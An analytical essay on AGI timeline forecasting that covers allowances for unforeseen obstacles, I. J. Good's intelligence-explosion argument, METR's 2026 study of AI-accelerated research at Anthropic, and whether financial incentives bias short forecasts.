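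The list shows that "models can't do this yet" is a poor reason to think they won't do it soon. It is less informative about unknown obstacles, because thousands of researchers can work on a limit once someone has announced it. Almost all of Patel's examples come from mathematics, where results are easiest to check, and people are more likely to remember limits that models have overcome than ones that remain. The founders of AI could have made a similar list in 1965, including draughts, algebra and geometry proofs, four years before anyone identified the frame problem.

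The trends show no sign of a new obstacle so far. As thezvi notes, the AI Futures Project had expected benchmark progress to slow, if anything, but it sped up. This is mildly reassuring, but a problem that is invisible in small cases wouldn't appear in the trend until the tasks became long or varied enough to expose it.

### Making room for unknown obstacles

In September, Patel asked three researchers for the most likely reason that an explosion in AI progress might not have happened by 2036. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought models might repeatedly impress people at first and then turn out to have poor judgement. Beren Millidge, of the AI company Zyphra, suggested that AI might do brilliantly on every benchmark and still not cope with the real world. O'Neill thought progress might require a new method that existing AI could not invent. All three still expected very capable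 AI within a few years.

Scott Alexander does something similar for a numerical forecast on Astral Codex Ten. His reasons for later dates include a shortage of training data near the top of the human range and memory problems that written notes can't make up for. He also leaves some probability for dates after 2045 in case he is "fundamentally wrong about everything". That probability allows for obstacles he can't foresee, as early AI researchers didn't foresee the frame problem.

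One way to make the allowance is to combine two forecasts. If *q* is the chance that a serious unknown obstacle exists, then

P(AGI by a given date) = (1 − *q*) × P(if there is no obstacle) + *q* × P(if there is one)

Suppose a bold forecaster at the end of 2026 thinks AGI has a 30% chance of arriving each year if nothing unexpected gets in the way, and a 4% chance each year if something does. The table shows how the forecast changes as *q* increases.

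| Chance of an unknown obstacle | AGI by end of 2028 | By end of 2031 | By end of 2036 | Even odds by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 83% | 97% | late 2028 | 2033 |
| 25% | 40% | 67% | 81% | autumn 2029 | 2049 |
| 50% | 29% | 51% | 65% | autumn 2031 | 2066 |

Allowing for a 25% chance of an obstacle delays the median forecast date for AGI by less than a year, but it delays the date by which AGI is 90% likely by 16 years. The forecaster should therefore keep a substantial chance of AGI soon and put much more probability on dates decades away, rather than add a few years to every date.

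Choosing *q* is harder. Brooks's comparison suggests a crude method. If a technology's run has already lasted *T* years and we have no idea how far through it we are, the chance that it ends within the next *t* years is *t*/(*T* + *t*). Counting from 2012, when deep learning began to dominate computer vision, gives a 10/24 chance, or 42%, that its run ends in the next ten years. Counting from the first work on neural networks, about 80 years ago, gives 10/90, or 11%. The method gives no way to choose between these start dates, and the end of a run wouldn't necessarily come before AGI. Still, it suggests that setting *q* near zero would be overconfident.

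Some forecasters who disagree about 2028 may differ mainly in how much they allow for unforeseen obstacles. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that a rapid acceleration will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. His forecast roughly resembles the bottom row of the table, with a real chance of something dramatic soon and a lot of probability much later.

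The allowance should also grow with each year that passes without AGI. If the forecaster in the middle row reaches the end of 2031 without AGI, the chance that an obstacle exists rises from 25% to about 62%, because AGI would probably have arrived by then without one. The forecaster's estimate of the chance of AGI within the next year falls from about 24% at the start to 14%. A forecaster who left no room for an obstacle would still give 30% every year.

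## AI that speeds up AI research, in 1965 and in 2026

Many of the shortest timelines depend on a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, and the research produces better AI that speeds it up even more. The AI Futures Project brought its dates forward in November 2026 mainly because it thought this was already happening. I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes, published the idea in 1965, long before language models.

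### Good's intelligence explosion

Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. His argument went like this:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
2. Those machines could design better ones again, and so on.
3. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

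The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", as long as it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Minsky similarly wrote in *Scientific American* in 1966 that a rapid evolutionary process would begin once programs could really improve themselves.

In 1962, Good guessed that the machine would arrive in 1978, 16 years later. In 1965, he thought it would probably arrive within the twentieth century. By 1970, his guess had moved to around 1994, and the wait had grown to 24 years.

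Good had almost no evidence in 1965 for a loop in which machines design ever better machines. The best example was probably Arthur Samuel's draughts program, which played against itself and adjusted how much weight it gave to various features of the board. But Samuel had written the list of features, and the program couldn't add to it or change how it learned, so its play improved only up to a point. A program could evidently improve itself, but nobody had seen one improvement make the next one easier. Good instead argued that a machine defined as better than people at everything must also be better at designing machines. That doesn't establish how much better the next machine would be or how long it would take to design.

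Still, the loop wasn't what made Good's dates wrong. In his argument, the explosion starts only after somebody has built an ultraintelligent machine, and nobody did, so his theory was never tested. Today's forecasters think the loop starts much earlier, with AI that is still worse than people at many things. The loop can then make AGI arrive sooner, so a mistake about it could make their forecasts too early. The earlier start also means that researchers can already look for the loop.

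### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

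The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. The data include models that outsiders can't use. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October.

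METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace of progress has risen from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without it would be 1.2. Progress would then be about 1.7 times as fast with AI as without it (2/1.2), which matches the figure Lifland and colleagues used. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

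Some of the reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI are public. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, points out that progress sped up around the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. One researcher told METR that Anthropic was finding very promising directions because people could throw ten ideas at Claude and see which ones worked. This evidence fits METR's explanation but isn't conclusive, because a better training method could have both made Claude a better programmer and raised its test scores.

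The machines Good imagined would design their successors by themselves, but people still run the research at Anthropic and use Claude mainly as an assistant. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts many of METR's conclusions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says METR found that AI working on its own can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model. METR also saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

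METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, according to thezvi, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The missing parts include an analysis of what might hold progress back. McCandlish defends the removals by arguing that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but the public gets METR's opinion and only some of the grounds for it. METR admits that readers have to rely on its judgement more than they should. Its conclusion deserves as much weight as a well-informed expert's opinion, but less than a result that other researchers could check.

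### Is it really twice as fast?

The 1.9 figure depends on the analyst's method. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's alternative analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, though Rodriguez says almost all were near two.

Toby Ord has made one of the strongest objections. Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, and bigger runs tend to produce a one-off jump in ability. Ord finds that if the line allows for a jump at Mythos, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. dprkay replotted METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits quite well. dprkay thinks METR has ruled out a jump with no acceleration afterwards. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the main part that Anthropic let it publish. He is right about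 what METR relied on, but outsiders can't use the unpublished part to choose between 1.4 and 1.9.

Anthropic may also have been catching up with its rivals. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress or it had tuned its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies had. A company that improves 1.4 times as fast as its rivals gains about five months on them in a year, and Anthropic could easily have been five months behind on benchmarks in October 2025. Catching up could explain much of the result. But Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked this with public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's finding, and was convinced by it.

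OpenAI's figures are harder to explain if AI is now driving progress everywhere. Its researchers use agents heavily, yet its internal version of the index has risen only about a sixth faster than Epoch AI's estimate for the whole field. Claude may be more useful for research than OpenAI's models, or the two companies' indexes may not be comparable. But a sceptic can reasonably ask why AI would speed up research so much more at one company than at the other.

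Progress can also speed up without a feedback loop. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability, and attributed it to reasoning models. Reasoning models can't fully explain the acceleration at Anthropic, because METR's baseline already includes about a year of them. But Epoch's finding shows that one new method can speed up progress, and another might have done so in late 2025.

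According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis leaves open how much came from AI. METR has ruled out only faster growth in training compute as an explanation, and companies can also spend more on experiments, data and staff. The two findings may be partly compatible, because a company that has AI agents do more of its research also has to pay for the computing power they use.

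The index could overstate or understate the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists two of METR's reasons why the true acceleration might be smaller: the index measures tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But the index may also miss some progress, because scores on mathematics tests haven't started rising much faster even though AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

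Together, these objections are a better case for a 1.4-fold speedup than for no speedup. If progress is 1.4 times as fast and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI is making progress about 1.3 times as fast as it would otherwise be. That would still be a real effect, but much smaller than a 1.7-fold speedup.

### What the companies measure

Anthropic has published several measures of how much AI helps its research, and they give very different answers.

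| Measure | What it counts | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in AECI | Rate of improvement in test scores, compared with the earlier rate | 1.7 times, or 1.9 with newer unreleased models |
| Merged code | Code that contributors add to the company's software per day, compared with 2021–2024 | 8 times, in the second quarter of 2026 |
| Work that Claude "leads" | Share of research in which Claude does most of the task under human supervision | About a quarter, in August 2026 |
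| Staff polls | Employees' guesses about how much more productive AI makes them | About 12 times, in October 2026 |

The staff polls give the largest number and are the least reliable. They were informal Slack polls, and METR treats them as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. In a May review, METR (2026) had already said that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

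The code figure is more objective, but code is only part of research. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, argues that under standard economic assumptions, eight times as much code implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher can do. Some of his colleagues disagree. A simple version of the argument assumes that output rises with code to the power *c*, where *c* is the share of research work that consists of coding. With *c* at one third, output doubles:

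8^(1/3) = 2

This assumes that the extra code is as useful as the old code. A reader replying to Kwa suggested that people may be testing more ideas because testing has become easy, while finding good ones about as often as before. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that code rose far more than software releases, which gives some support to that view.

OpenAI's main published measures, its "automated research intern" and its agents' success rates, show what tasks AI can do at work. But a company could automate many tasks without making its models improve any faster, if those tasks weren't what was slowing the research.

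Anthropic has also set a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers the precautions it will take as its models improve. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if the increase plausibly comes from automation rather than from computing power or other inputs.

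In August Anthropic said publicly that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. Rodriguez reports that METR got a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers, so the statement was true but not very informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models of mid-July may already have crossed the threshold, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said in a filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed the threshold.

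### Why double the progress takes far more than double the labour

Cotra, who did not take part in METR's study, argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast.

AI progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods, which get more out of the same compute. If compute isn't growing any faster than before, any speedup has to come from better methods. Suppose each used to provide one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four while compute still provides one, methods have to provide three, so they must improve three times as fast. If compute used to provide only a third of the progress, methods must improve 2.5 times as fast to double the total.

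Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple formula in which labour and experiments matter equally:

rate of discovery = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power for experiments, discovering improvements three times as fast takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for a speedup of two to three times, which takes four to nine times as much labour. She then raises her estimate to about ten times as much, because researchers have already found the easier improvements and each new one takes more work.

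Cotra's estimate is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported, and she finds the agreement surprisingly good. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the polls are weak and her estimate depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. If labour's exponent were 0.7 instead of 0.5, tripling the rate of discovery would take about five times as much labour. If the exponent were 0.3, it would take 39 times as much, and it would be hard to believe that AI had supplied that much labour.

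Kwa's lower bound gives a very different result in Cotra's formula. Doubling labour makes discovery √2, or 1.4, times as fast, and progress as a whole only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. Ryan Greenblatt had expected something close to that for 2026 before METR's report changed his mind. Kwa estimated a minimum, and only for coding agents in the spring, so his figure doesn't contradict METR's. But it shows that even a large increase in code doesn't imply that progress has doubled.

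### When a speed-up keeps going

Even if AI has doubled the pace of progress, the loop won't necessarily keep accelerating. If AI gave researchers ten times as much labour and then stopped improving as a research assistant, they would make discoveries faster for a while, but they would also use up the easier ones faster, and progress would slow again. Progress would stay at the new pace only if the help from AI kept growing.

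A simple model shows how much it has to grow. Call the progress that Anthropic used to make in a year one step. Each step multiplies the available research labour by *a*, because better AI can do more of the work, and makes the next step *d* times as hard. If computing power for experiments stays the same, Cotra's formula says that the rate of discovery rises by √*a*. The time each step takes is therefore multiplied by

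*d* / √*a*

If √*a* is bigger than *d*, each step takes less time than the last. If √*a* is smaller, each step takes longer, even though AI is doing more research than ever. The table starts with a step that takes six months, half as long as it would at the old pace.

| Labour after each step | Next step is harder by | Months taken by the first five steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.5 times | 6, 4.5, 3.4, 2.5, 1.9 | Explosion |
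| 4 times | 2 times | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | Steady |
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 6, 6.4, 6.8, 7.2, 7.6 | Slow decline |
| 4 times | 3 times | 6, 9, 13.5, 20, 30 | Rapid decline |

All four rows begin with the doubled pace METR estimates, so the estimate can't show which row Anthropic is in. Rodriguez describes a more extreme possibility, in which two years of progress take six months, then three months, then six weeks. For each step to take half as long as the last, √*a* has to be twice *d*. If each step makes the next one 1.5 times as hard, each step has to multiply labour by nine.

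The model leaves out growth in computing power for experiments, which would shorten the steps in every row. That speedup would come from spending more money rather than from AI improving itself, and it would weaken once budgets grew more slowly. The model also treats research as a single activity. If AI can't help with some essential part, that part will eventually hold up everything else.

Economists have started to study the loop in more detail. In July 2026, METR published Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham's introduction to a paper that models how AI could accelerate its own development and whether the feedback could sustain itself. Such a model still needs good estimates of how much labour each improvement adds and how much harder each improvement makes the next. AI companies probably have the most informative data on both.

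In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that the study led him to think better AI adds much more research labour than he had believed. He finds weaker evidence that extra labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. If Anthropic has doubled its pace mainly by adding labour, the most pessimistic views about that shortage must be wrong, but the shortage could still start to hold research back later. Some improvements may also work only in bigger training runs, so researchers couldn't find them without more compute. He also thinks a given amount of research may produce somewhat more progress than he had assumed.

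Davidson therefore moved strongly towards shorter timelines but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion. Someone could reject Good's explosion entirely and still expect AGI soon, because a single lasting increase in the pace of research can bring AGI closer. If AGI was ten years away at the old pace, it is five years away at twice that pace and about seven at 1.4 times.

METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck from algorithms, computing power or data in the next 12 months. But it isn't confident about this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

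### From conjecture to measurement

In 1965, Good had a definition and a plausible argument. Forecasters now have test scores from before and after AI became useful in research, records of how much code people and agents write, and an outside group's opinion of the confidential data. AI does some of the work of improving AI at Anthropic and OpenAI, and no program did anything comparable in 1965, so a sceptic can no longer fairly call the feedback loop pure speculation.

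But a sceptic can still deny several claims that the shortest timelines depend on. Progress may have sped up by a factor closer to 1.4 than 2, and AI may not be the main cause. The speedup may also be largely confined to tasks with clear answers, or to one company that was catching up. Even if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, the difficulty of finding improvements may grow faster than AI's ability to find them. Nobody outside Anthropic can rule out any of these possibilities, because so much of the evidence is secret.

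Test scores over the next year should help show which row of the table Anthropic is in. If it is in the top row, its scores should rise at well over twice the old rate by late 2027, even without faster growth in computing power. If the rate stays near twice the old one, progress will still be fast, but forecasters will have much less reason to predict that it will keep accelerating. A return to the old rate would suggest that most of the acceleration came from a new method, a burst of spending or a company catching up with its rivals.

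## Who gains from optimistic forecasts

Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, two weeks after METR reported that AI was speeding up the company's research. Sceptics have long suspected that money partly motivates forecasts of imminent AGI. Such a forecast can help sell shares even if the forecaster dreads AGI, so "optimistic" here means only expecting it soon.

People who blame incentives may be making any of three claims:

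- People say what pays. If so, their public dates should be earlier than their private ones, and should move later once they have nothing left to sell.
- People who already expect AGI soon are more likely to go into the field. In that case, insiders should give early dates in private too, and keep giving them after they leave.
- Optimists get more attention. The forecasts people hear should then be earlier than the answers a survey gets from similar forecasters.

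Money can also change what people sincerely believe. AI Impacts lists wishful thinking and self-serving bias among the possible reasons some groups expect AGI sooner than others. A forecaster who repeats a profitable forecast in private may therefore be sincere and still be influenced by money.

### Research money in the 1960s

In the 1960s the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) paid for much of the AI research at MIT and Stanford. Patrick Winston's later remark about "ever-increasing exaggeration" is the best-known admission that researchers oversold their work to get funding. Moravec's recollection that they kept quiet about their weak computers also suggests overselling. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Moravec claimed that John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine within a decade.

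The most famous predictions weren't addressed to funders, though. Simon gave his 1957 talk to a society of operations researchers, and his 1960 prediction comes from an argument about which jobs people would keep. Minsky's 1967 prediction is on the second page of a textbook. Funders may have read these, and the fame may have helped both men get grants. But J. C. R. Licklider, who took charge of ARPA's computing research in 1962, had written two years earlier that the wait for AGI might be ten years or 500, so researchers probably didn't have to promise him AGI by 1980.

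Winston's explanation doesn't fit the timing of the forecasts very well either. If scarce money led to exaggeration, the most optimistic forecasts should have come after the funding cuts of the early 1970s. Muehlhauser found that few experts after about 1973 discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. In 1977 McCarthy said it would need conceptual breakthroughs and take five to 500 years. In 1984, near the peak of the expert systems boom, senior researchers warned their colleagues against hype in a panel discussion and introduced the term "AI winter". Winston may have been thinking of exaggerated claims about particular programs, which don't require a date for AGI.

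### What is at stake now

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its share offering, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) calls the largest in history. The previous record was SpaceX's $75 billion in June. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* values the company at about $1.5 trillion at the offer price, counting employees' options and restricted shares. The company's value briefly rose above $2 trillion in early trading.

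Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also made $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, more than twice Anthropic's revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Its leaders therefore need investors to expect a lot more growth. The commitments suggest that the leaders expect it too, although much of the money at risk belongs to other people.

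OpenAI needs investors' confidence too. It had hoped to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but AI shares fell. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Raises $11 Billion At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, the company then closed the first $11 billion of a smaller round. Investors can change their minds about these companies quickly. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) reports that some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, after seeing some of its finances.

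Anthropic's pitch to investors relies partly on the expectation of fast AI progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. An investor who thinks self-improvement is decades away has much less reason to buy the shares.

### Comparing people with different stakes

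If money were the main cause of short timelines, people who don't profit from AI should give clearly later dates. The table compares several groups, using the definitions given earlier with their forecasts.

| Group | What a short timeline might bring them | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders of AI companies | Investment, higher share prices | AGI in 2–5 years |
| AI Futures Project (non-profit) | Attention, donations | 35–65% chance before 2028 of AI that beats top experts at virtually everything |
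| Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic before his shares vested | Attention | AI could be out of control by the end of 2027 |
| AI researchers in the 2023 survey | Interest in their field | 50% chance by 2047 that AI beats humans at every task |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Interest in their field, for many of them | AGI in 2050 (median, if before 2100) |
| Superforecasters | Very little | AGI in 2047 (median, if before 2100) |

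The company leaders' range comes from *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice. 80,000 Hours says the leaders are easy to dismiss because they are selected for optimism and want to raise funds, but that they also know the most about unreleased systems and have been among the most accurate about recent progress. It expects progress to be slower than they say, perhaps by only a few years.

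The leaders give much earlier dates than the expert panel, but the AI Futures Project, which sells no AI, gives dates at least as early as the leaders'. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. Ege Erdil co-founded an AI company, yet he gives a later date for full automation, around 2040.

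The panel results don't support the idea that experts give early dates to promote their field either. Superforecasters have less to gain from AI than the experts do, yet their median date for AGI is three years earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Only the gap between experts and the public is large, but experts promoting their field should have given the earliest dates.

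Non-profit forecasters aren't entirely independent of the companies or of each other. Mother Jones describes the AI safety community as a small world and notes that Ajeya Cotra of METR and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, are married. Agreement between people with such close ties is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers, because they could adopt each other's mistakes even without a financial motive.

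### Why the gap is hard to interpret

Researchers at AI companies could forecast AGI much sooner than other researchers do simply because people who expect it soon are more likely to join. Suppose AI researchers' honest forecasts are spread evenly from 2027 to 2067, with a median of 2047. If only the quarter with the earliest forecasts join AI companies, the median inside the companies is 2032, 15 years earlier than in the field as a whole. This gap arises even though nobody has exaggerated or learned anything by joining.

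Long before today's valuations, AI Impacts found that the median AGI researcher in its collection of public forecasts expected AGI about two decades sooner than the median researcher in other areas of AI. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* reports that the gap was only about five years between the most optimistic members of each group, but at least sixty years between the least optimistic. Futurists, who mostly had no AI product to sell, were about as optimistic as the AGI researchers. This looks more like optimists choosing these fields than people promoting a product, though the samples were small.

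AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* suggests two other explanations, either of which would produce much the same gap between AGI researchers' forecasts and everyone else's. The researchers may be underestimating how long their own project will take, as people tend to do. Or they may know more than others because news takes time to spread.

Interviews provide a little more evidence of forecasters' motives than their predicted dates do. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and promised them anonymity. Those at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. The company researchers had little to gain from promoting their employers anonymously, which suggests that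 they meant what they said. Some of them also said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the companies, which supports the selection explanation.

The same study included four people who had left the companies, and their views were mixed. They should have become more sceptical after leaving if the companies had been paying them to be optimistic, and stayed optimistic if they had already believed it before joining. Four people are too few to show which explanation is right, and only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part in the study.

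Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that he had given up his equity to leave. More precisely, he left after four months, and employees' shares vest only after six, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He says he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, adds that he still holds shares in OpenAI.

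Coxon's forecast stayed short after he left Anthropic. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes him as saying that colleagues there called the next year or two "crunch time for humanity". He also said that executives and senior researchers choose moderate words for the press and express more fear in private. The sales explanation predicts that they would be bolder in public. But this is one man's account of private conversations, and he was trying to raise the alarm.

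People who resign over safety are also bound to be unusually worried about AI. A researcher who decides that AGI is forty years away can change jobs without telling anyone, whereas Coxon's announcement drew more than 125 million views. So his case supports the claim about attention but counts against the one about money.

Surveys reduce this problem by including people who would never have published a forecast. This may be why their dates were about a decade later than those in AI Impacts' collection of public statements. Even surveys may contain too many optimists, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns, and no expert has a track record of predicting AGI. Survey answers can also shift a lot without any change in who is invited. The median forecast in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* was 13 years earlier than in the previous year's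 survey, a bigger change than the usual gap between surveys and public statements.

### Calls for a slower pace

In September 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that developers must improve AI more slowly. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies also called for a slower pace that year. Simple salesmanship doesn't explain these calls, since a company about to sell shares would not normally ask for limits on its product. It also doesn't explain why Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in reply to Coxon that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%, and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

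Marcus argues that warnings about imminent AGI gave AI companies "essentially free publicity", made them rich, and helped convince the White House that language models were vital to the nation's survival. He mostly means warnings from campaigners outside the companies, and he accepts that most of them meant well. His argument is therefore about the effect of the warnings, which nobody need have intended. Company leaders could also have noticed this effect and made use of it.

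Anthropic's prospectus offers a partial test of whether the company uses fear of extinction to attract investors, because it was written for people deciding whether to buy shares. Mowshowitz finds that it mentions existential risk only briefly and is written to make Anthropic sound like a normal company, which suggests that its managers didn't expect this fear to sell shares. But lawyers write these documents cautiously, and the prospectus does promote self-improving AI, which is also part of the story Marcus objects to.

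Amodei's call also required little sacrifice from Anthropic. By Mowshowitz's account, the company will accept embedded outside evaluators even if its competitors don't, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. A general slowdown would keep the leading companies ahead. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that the company's systems were safe, whatever the business pressure. Holding back a valuable model for months while competitors release theirs would be much better evidence of Anthropic's motives than anything it has published.

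Some critics treat both the bold promises and the warnings of company leaders as salesmanship. They may be right, but if no statement by a leader could count against their theory, such statements can't count in its favour either. Leaders who are completely sincere could also be wrong about the date, as Simon was, though he seems to have believed his predictions.

### Sceptics have something to lose too

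Academics told Field and colleagues that academia rewards scepticism. One professor said that people who don't criticise seem not to know enough, and a student said that anyone who raises an intelligence explosion risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A company researcher thought academics feared losing funding if they discussed it. These pressures could make academics' dates too late, just as share prices could make company leaders' dates too early.

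Well-known sceptics also have reputations to protect. Marcus has pointed out the weaknesses of neural networks since 1998, and he would be embarrassed if they produced AGI by 2028. This is no reason to think his criticisms are wrong, and anyone who dismisses them because of his motives should be equally willing to dismiss Amodei's forecasts.

### Testimony and data

If a company leader would predict AGI soon whatever the facts, the prediction is not evidence for or against short timelines. Motives matter much less when other people can check the evidence. Anthropic had a great deal to gain from a proof of the Riemann hypothesis the day after its listing, but the software that checked the proof would have rejected an invalid step from anyone. Readers can only partly check METR's study of Anthropic, because its main evidence is redacted. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it depends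 on them for access, and one of the report's co-authors received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project.

A company's data deserves extra weight when it goes against the company's interests. While OpenAI was struggling to raise money in November, it published unflattering figures on its rate of progress and its agents' failures. Flattering figures call for more caution, even if they are accurate, because a company can choose which measurements to release. The best protection is a test that outsiders design and run, as Epoch AI did when it tested the newest models on its own staff's work.
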